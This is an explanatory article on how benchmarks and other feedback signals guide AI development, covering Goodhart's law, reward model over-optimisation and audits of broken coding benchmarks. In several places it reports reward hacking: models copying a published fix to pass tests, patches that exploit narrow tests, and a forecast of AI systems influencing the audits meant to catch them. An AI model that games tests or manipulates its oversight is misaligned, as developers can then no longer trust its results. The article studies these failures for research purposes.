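# Alternatives to benchmarks for guiding the improvement of AI systems

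## How benchmarks are used to improve AI systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems or successive versions of one system. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, medical exam questions, or bugs to fix in a program. Most people see benchmark scores in announcements of new models, but developers also use them during development. A team tries a change, runs the tasks again, and usually keeps the change if the score goes up.

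AI developers rely on benchmarks because theory seldom predicts how a change to a large neural network will alter its behaviour. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes careful testing in AI as a substitute for the prior understanding that engineers in older fields have.

A benchmark score is one kind of feedback signal, meaning any information about a system's behaviour that people use to decide how to change it. Other kinds include expert reviews of its output, user ratings and complaints, logs of the system in use, and trials that measure what happens to the people who rely on it. Each is slower, more expensive or noisier than a benchmark. Developers still want them because a benchmark measures only what its tasks and scoring rule cover.

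### A coding task with prewritten tests

Suppose a calendar program drops every event on 29 February. A user reports the bug, and a programmer fixes it and adds a test, a few lines of code that create an event on 29 February 2028 and check that the calendar keeps it. Public software projects contain many examples like this, and each one can become a task for an AI system.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds bug-fixing tasks in bulk for training Alibaba's Qwen models. The pipeline separates the programmer's fix from the tests and restores the program to its broken state. It then checks that the tests fail on the broken program and pass on the fixed one. The AI system gets the bug report and the broken program, then reads files, runs commands and edits the code. When it stops, the tests run on the edited program. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark,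 works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The benchmark score is the share of tasks the system solves.

Passing the tests is a proxy, a quantity that developers measure in place of what they care about. They want the calendar to work, and perhaps the next programmer to be able to read the code. A patch that treats 2028 as a special case would pass the test but lose the event again in 2032. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a model can pass the tests and still be wrong on inputs that the tests do not cover. Nguyen defends proxies on the grounds that nobody can try a system on every possible input. A benchmark has to be a sample, and it is a good one if it captures enough of real use to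 predict how the system will do there.

A field outcome is a real-world result that the system is meant to produce, such as a patient recovering or code staying in use. The company behind the coding tool Cursor directly tracks one, which Heule and Katz call the "Keep Rate" in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It is the fraction of the AI's proposed code changes that remain in the user's files after a set time. The measure is imperfect, since people sometimes keep bad code, but it reflects the tool's purpose much more closely than a test result does.

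### One turn of the development loop

The loop starts when someone proposes adding a source of training data, altering the training procedure, or changing the harness (the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools). The team builds a version with the change, holds everything else as constant as it can, and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. If the new version does better, it becomes the baseline for the next proposal.

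The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 language models together with their data and code, providing an unusually full public record of this work. To choose training examples for the reasoning version, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, first trained a model on a base mix of 100,000 examples. They then trained further models, each on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one candidate source. In two cases, they replaced the coding examples in the base mix instead of adding to it. They tested every model on the same nine benchmarks.

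| Training data | Average of nine benchmarks | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | One of two coding benchmarks | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 31.0 |
| Base plus instruction-following examples | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 | 31.3 |
| Base plus checked mathematics solutions | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 | 35.5 |
| Base with its code examples swapped for another set | 34.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 33.0 |

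The scores narrowed the options but did not settle what to include. The mathematics solutions were an easy decision. The instruction-following examples raised the average by almost seven points but lowered the score on a coding benchmark by ten, so the team had to judge whether the gain was worth the loss. The final mix contains some of the swapped code examples, even though they did worse than the base mix on eight of the nine benchmarks. The team kept a portion of every source because each generally helped on at least one benchmark. The swapped code helped only on GPQA, by two points. That gain may well have been chance, because GPQA was the noisiest benchmark in the team's later measurements, with a typical spread of about 1.5 points between runs of the same model.

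Developers test most ideas on much smaller models because training and evaluating a large one is too expensive to repeat for each idea. For the large Olmo 3 reasoning model, this took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which the team estimates cost $2.75 million. But small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, and then their scores don't show which of two versions is better. Ettinger and colleagues therefore based early decisions on the probability the model assigned to a correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This measure improves smoothly even while the model still gets every question wrong, but it is a proxy for the benchmark score, which is itself a proxy.

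The team also set aside four benchmarks and did not run them until the model was ready for release. Results on these four might show whether the many small decisions had merely fitted the model to the other benchmarks.

An AI agent can run the whole loop. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on the training code of a small language model. The agent had one file to edit, one metric to improve and a time limit for each experiment. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Applied together to a larger model, these changes cut its training time by 11%. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents can do the same for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. The hard part is then finding a metric worth improving. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's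 dilemma* that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", where hill-climbing means raising a score step by step.

### Choosing between versions and training on the score

In everything described so far, the score serves as a selection signal: a person or program uses it to choose between finished versions, and the score itself changes nothing inside the model. This choice can come even before training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor used internal evaluations, along with running cost and speed, to decide which existing model to build Composer 2 on.

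A score can also be a reward signal, which training uses to change the model in whatever way raises the score. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its writing is partly random. A program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Over many thousands of tasks, the average reward rises.

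For the calendar task the scoring program can be very short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a minimal one that saves the model's code, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or if three seconds run out. Olmo 3 shows what happens to that number next. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

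Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$, the "advantage", determines how much and in which direction the attempt changes the model's weights. Say the model tries the calendar repair eight times and succeeds three times. The mean reward is 0.375, so each success gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so a task is useful as a source of reward only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Ettinger and colleagues drop groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

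Developers have some freedom in what they reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the all-or-nothing rule with a reward equal to the share of tests passed, which gives some credit to a half-working program. Ma and colleagues use a program verifier, software that tries to prove that code meets a formal specification for every possible input. Their reward is the weighted share of the proof's steps that succeed. It outperformed every other training signal they compared, including a plain pass-or-fail reward. In a version of the task where the agent also had to deliver a working repair, graded by each project's withheld tests, the share of new issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. For Composer 2, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items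 unfinished.

Developers can use the same tests for training and evaluation, but they try to use different tasks for each. A model that has trained on a benchmark's tasks may score well on them without being able to do new ones, a problem known as contamination. The Olmo team found and removed passages in its later training data that overlapped with test items.

Scoring errors also have different effects in selection and in training. If the tests wrongly accept the patch that only works in 2028, a score used for selection comes out slightly too high. In training, the same mistake makes the model more likely to write similar patches. The Qwen Team also describes the reverse error, where tests reject a correct solution and training then discourages it. Reinforcement learning optimizes against a scoring rule far more heavily than selection does, since a team may compare dozens of versions, while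 training on Olmo 3's scale draws on some 100,000 tasks with several attempts at each. This makes the scoring rule prone to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

### What benchmarks do well

The case for benchmarks is easiest to see by comparing them with A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Heule and Katz describe an A/B test at Cursor in which a more expensive model summarised long sessions so that the coding agent could continue from a shorter record. The team shelved the idea because real usage showed a negligible difference in the quality of the agent's work. This was a valuable finding, and testing on actual users made it convincing.

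A/B testing is also slow. Anthropic says it takes days or weeks, provided the product has enough users, and it covers only changes that the company is willing to release. An automated benchmark can run on every change to the code, over thousands of tasks, before any user is involved. If the new version deletes a calendar, only a copy on a test machine is lost. The developer can restore the same starting state and run the task again the next day, or a year later with a different model.

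Public benchmarks also allow comparison between laboratories. Cursor reported that Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, and other developers can run their own models on both. Nguyen attributes much of the field's pace to such shared benchmarks, because methods that raise scores spread and others are abandoned. Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, is more realistic but does not allow this comparison. Its tasks come from its own engineers' sessions with the product, and the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two of the SWE-bench sets. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, but outside laboratories cannot check that score.

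Benchmarks are also useful for catching regressions. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, argue that the main purpose of a test suite is to give confidence that a change has not made the system worse overall, and that this matters more than a 2% gain. They also point out that teams often see a combined score move by a few points and have no idea why.

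### Five questions for comparing signals

The Qwen Team judges a signal by whether developers can produce it cheaply at scale, how much of the user's intent it reflects, and whether it holds up against a model that is training to satisfy it. On that scheme tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover a thin layer of what the user wanted, while expert review is faithful and robust and does not scale. A developer choosing what to act on also needs to know about delay and noise, which makes five questions:

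1. Does the signal track what people care about?
2. How soon does it arrive?
3. What does it cost?
4. How noisy is it?
5. How easily can someone, or the model itself, game it?

To find out whether a benchmark's scores track performance in real use, developers have to compare them with a second measurement that is closer to that use. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* reports, for example, that CursorBench ranked models in an order closer to their results with real users than public benchmarks did. The measures of success with users were Cursor's own and were also proxies.

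Benchmarks usually give results faster and with fewer resources than the alternatives, but they can still take a lot of computing. Ettinger and colleagues used between 10 and 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the recipe for their smaller reasoning model, which writes at length before it answers. Someone also has to build the tasks and update them as the product changes.

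Some benchmarks are much noisier than others, which a published score doesn't show. The Olmo team ran 14 models three times each and found a typical standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A one-point improvement could therefore easily be noise on GPQA but is worth taking seriously on MMLU. Repeated runs help but take more compute. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of a single run and prefer to track pass rates over many runs.

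How easily a signal can be gamed depends partly on how the developer uses it. A set of tests that works well for choosing between two honest attempts at a repair may fail once a model has trained against it for weeks. The Qwen Team caught models searching for the original programmer's published repair. Copying that repair passes every test but doesn't show whether the model could have found the fault itself.

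## Why optimising a measure neglects what it leaves out

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, quotes the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 warning that a pattern in economic data is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it". A central bank might notice that prices rise faster when the money supply grows faster. If it then starts controlling the money supply, banks and borrowers adapt, and the old pattern no longer predicts prices.

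The psychologist Donald Campbell had published similar ideas about social reforms in 1969. He later added that pressure on an indicator also distorts the activity it tracks, as when a school fills its lessons with test practice to raise scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the familiar short version, about measures that become targets, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

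The adage doesn't quantify what a developer loses by optimising a score. The size of the loss, if any, depends on why the score and the goal diverge.

### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, and most later work uses their terms. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

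In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky error. If a team runs ten versions of a model once each on a noisy benchmark and keeps the top scorer, that version will usually score lower when run on it again.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training examples, a grader may learn to score longer answers higher. A model then trained against this grader writes answers far longer than any in the examples, and at that length extra words stop improving the answer.

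The causal kind arises when the measure and the goal usually occur together, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of tests that programmers write for their own code. Careful programmers write more tests, so tests are a sign of good code. A model told to add tests can write ones that pass without doing any of the careful work that usually accompanies them.

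In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something games the measure. A company might train on a public benchmark's questions to raise its leaderboard rank, or a coding model might look up the published fix instead of finding the bug.

*Embedded Agency* treats regressional failures as the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors are can correct for them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger and there may be no sign of this in the ordinary range.

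### Picking the winner of a noisy comparison

To calculate the regressional case, suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a system. Their true quality $X$ follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The benchmark adds independent noise $Z$ with the same average and variance, so the score $S = X + Z$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

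The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of a score is real:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

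With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 1.8 and the other half of the apparent gain is luck. A wider search increases both true quality and luck in the same proportion.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
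| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting with the noisy benchmark still achieved about 70% of the quality that a perfect benchmark would have, whereas a random pick would have had an expected quality of 0. But the developer would be wrong to treat the winner's score of 3.5 as its true quality. Running the winner again gives a fair estimate if the noise comes from randomness in the run. If the error is in the tasks, such as a test that accepts a bad patch, a second run will repeat it and only new tasks will help.

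If a team ran ten equally good models once each on a benchmark as noisy as GPQA, the top score would on average be about 2.3 points above their true score. The team might well report an improvement where there was none.

Under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected quality, so more selection never does harm. This result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If both follow power laws, where extreme values are much more common, and the error has the thicker tail, then the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores. For example, a grader might have a rare bug that gives an enormous score to one peculiar string of characters. A developer comparing twenty answers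 will probably never see that string, but a search through a billion answers may well select it.

### Divided effort

The qualities that a score omits suffer when they compete with the measured ones for a limited resource. Noise alone wastes part of a search but does not harm them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the economics of this competition for employees, beginning with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

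In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and an employer bases pay on the results it can observe. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes remodelling a house on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the measured result, the best one sets the bonus to zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all their effort into finishing on time. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and that the worker finds an hour on either task equally burdensome.

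A small example shows the size of the loss. Suppose a team spends a share $m$ of its effort on a measured quality and the remaining share $u$ on an unmeasured one, so that $m + u = 1$, and the total value is $2\sqrt{m} + 2\sqrt{u}$. The square roots mean that each quality improves quickly at first and more slowly as the team puts more effort into it.

| Effort on the measured quality | Score (measured part only) | Total value |
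|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Maximising the score gives a total value of 2.0, compared with 2.83 for an even split. Most of that loss comes at the end, where raising the measured share from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.10 to the score but takes 0.53 off the total. The last few points on a measure can therefore reduce the total far more than earlier ones.

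This result changes if effort on the measured quality also improves the unmeasured one. Suppose half of it carries over, so that the value is $2\sqrt{m} + 2\sqrt{u + m/2}$. Putting everything into the measured part now gives 3.41, against 3.15 for an even split, and is the best possible choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for this too. When the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, their formula for the best rate of reward on the first reduces to

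$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how fast the cost of further work on the second task rises as more of it is done. If the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the reward for the measured task should be smaller, possibly negative. If doing one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than its own benefit would justify.

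Training an AI system to improve one skill can improve or worsen another. In the Olmo 3 experiments, adding mathematics solutions also raised a coding score, while instruction-following examples lowered it. A developer can't tell from the theory which effect a given change will have.

In applying this to AI, someone has to decide who the worker is. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, cast the AI company as the worker and the benchmark's designer as the employer. For a benchmark with a single item, the best weight is

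$$v = \frac{x\,w}{x + r s}$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how readily the company can improve on it, $s$ is the noise in the result and $r$ is the company's dislike of risk. An ordinary average ignores all of these differences between items. Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard collection of academic test questions against a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. The questions seldom drew on those tasks, and the mathematics benchmarks did especially badly. The authors acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, scientific users and safety, so a different idea of social value could reorder the items.

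*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats the AI model as the worker. The model's effort is the finite amount of computation it can use on an answer. Wang and Huang assume that training makes the model respond partly to the evaluation and partly to what its developers want, with $\lambda$ as the evaluation's share. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more than their ideal amount of effort, and in typical cases get less. They call this distortion inevitable, but their proof assumes that effort on each quality is separate, which rules out the carry-over that reversed the result above.

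The theorem also gives the direction of the loss but not its size. In the square-root example, a model with $\lambda = 0.5$ would put 80% of its effort into the measured part and reach a value of 2.68, only 5% below the best possible. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the value falls to 2.19.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair can fail in its own way. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. This counts every pair equally, though in practice a few combinations may cause most of the harm.

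### Objectives that omit an attribute altogether

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when a system optimises an incomplete objective indefinitely. People in their model care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. A constraint limits how much of all $L$ attributes the world can have at once. The system changes the world step by step, solely to raise its objective.

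"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is represented by a number, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. The designers can measure revenue and, with more difficulty, engagement, so they put those two in the objective.

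Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Raising the first pair lowers the second, but the total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The objective counts only revenue and engagement, so the system keeps raising them until they are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

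The general theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit, whichever algorithm the system uses. The trade-offs must keep getting worse, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. In the recommendation example as worked here, nothing can go below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. The optimisation must also run to its limit, which no real training run does. If the system can hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, the loss disappears and each gain in the objective is a real gain, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is difficult when nobody has a full list of the attributes.

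### Measured curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. They studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as a reward signal. Measuring where the predictions diverge from real preferences would mean asking people about a huge number of answers at every stage of training. This would be expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The team then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

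They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, which is selection as in the calculation above. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the model itself. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

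$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve is a parabola. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well.

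One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth curve appears only when they are averaged over many questions.

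Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same distance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often add as a safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The team attributed the eventual decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, since the answers had become unlike those the proxy was trained to judge.

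The experiment is limited because its gold model stands in for people's labels, which can themselves differ from what people want. For instance, a labeller may prefer an answer that merely looks right. The team also considered its GPT-3-generation models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that, with GPT-4 judging the answers, the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it, and may have made it worse.

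Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply something Gao and colleagues could not pin down, which is how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. In their mathematical model the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, the data cannot support any further gain, and pushing harder only risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40%.

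Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters in their experiments. For the smallest proxy, the square-root curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, a plain logarithm 99.0% and a straight line 57%. This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish sharply, but much weaker evidence that they follow a square-root curve in particular. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. But the gold standard was again a model, and they list tests with human preferences as future work.

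### A world steered by what is easy to measure

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano extended the argument from single systems to society in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expects machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe even if no AI sets out to seize power.

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) reconstructs the argument as starting from the fact that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than others. Machine learning widens this gap because it works by trial and error, which requires a result that can be scored. For example, a police force can train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system could do this by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and improve their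 measures. This becomes harder as systems grow more capable, because they can also learn to influence the complaints, audits and surveys that would reveal a problem.

The first step has some present-day support. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen observes that the most common business uses of AI are recommendations, fraud detection and code, which all have clear, countable results. She compares this to looking for a lost key under the lamppost, and thinks companies may be dismissing valuable uses because they are hard to evaluate. Her observation concerns which products companies build, a much narrower matter than society losing control of its direction.

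Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, doubts that the decline would be slow. He thinks a system that optimises an easily measured goal hard enough would go to bizarre extremes, because no sharp line separates cutting crime through education or less lead pollution from cutting it by rewiring people's brains. Christiano's forecast also depends on hard-to-measure goals staying hard to measure. Better ways of judging truthfulness or good advice would narrow the gap between these goals and easily measured ones, which drives the decline he forecasts.

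### When raising a proxy does help

In the table of divided effort, a team that had spent nothing on the measured quality gained from every step towards an even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the shared limit that the increase uses up. In the recommendation example this is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute at level $s$, so revenue, at 2, starts out more than three times as sensitive as well-being, at 6.8. If the objective contains the most sensitive attributes, and the system wastes nothing, then small gains in the objective are real gains. This guarantee ends when the sensitivities become equal, which in this example happens when all four attributes are at 5. People have to change the objective or stop optimising before then.

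A proxy that correlates well with the goal is therefore worth optimising under fairly specific conditions:

- Its errors are modest compared with the real differences between candidates, and there are no freak high scores for a search to find.
- Work on the measured quality also improves the unmeasured ones, or leaves them alone, or the measured quality is the one in shortest supply.
- Optimisation stops while the outputs still resemble those on which people have checked the proxy.
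- The system cannot tamper with the measurement.

A correlation in past data establishes none of these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point but also rejects the claims that every proxy turns harmful and that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. It recommends validating a proxy under the optimisation pressure that developers will apply. For a benchmark, that means using a better measure to check whether the versions that training or selection produced are really better, since a correlation across older models is weak evidence about them.

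Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of reinforcement learning into $k$ stages, and training a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They assume that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from reducing the extremal part of the loss, so the part due to ordinary noise remains.

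The case for moderation is stronger for extremely capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They give conditions under which almost any such objective leads to catastrophe, because specifying a safe one would take an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is harmless, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

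## What benchmark scores miss and how they mislead

The theory of proxies assumes that a measure tracks the goal at least roughly. For many benchmarks, nobody has checked this by testing construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

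### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, examined how benchmark designers deal with this. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A small language model discarded papers that did not present a benchmark of language models' abilities, which left 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was for, how its designers chose and scored the tasks, and what evidence they offered.

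| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning. Many designers also reused questions that other people had written for another purpose. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

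The lack of statistical tests matters most for short benchmarks, and the 2025 AIME has only 30 questions. If those questions are a random sample of possible contest questions, the standard error of a model's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the model's true success rate and $n$ is the number of questions. For a model that solves 80% of such questions, this comes to 7.3 percentage points. Two models would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if the developer compares them question by question. With 500 questions, a difference of 5 points would be enough.

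The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some of the most widely used. And a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

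### Faulty tasks and graders

A benchmark can test the right ability and still score it wrongly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public coding tasks. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark after concluding that design faults and contamination had made SWE-bench Verified uninformative. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

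For the audit, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody looked closely at the tasks the filter had passed.

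The faults fell mainly into four groups, shown here with invented examples from the calendar program that drops events on 29 February.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details that the instructions never specified | The tests call a function by a name that the bug report doesn't mention | Too low |
| Instructions omit a requirement | The tests also expect a warning message that nobody asked for | Too low |
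| Tests cover too little | The tests check only 2028, so a patch for that year alone passes | Too high |
| Instructions mislead | The report asks for the event to move to 1 March, but the tests expect it on 29 February | Too low |

If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of the whole set, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete work. On others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the original patch. Any score above 70% therefore includes some passes that are weak evidence of programming ability. Fixing the broken tests would not fully solve the problem, since project maintainers have said they would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

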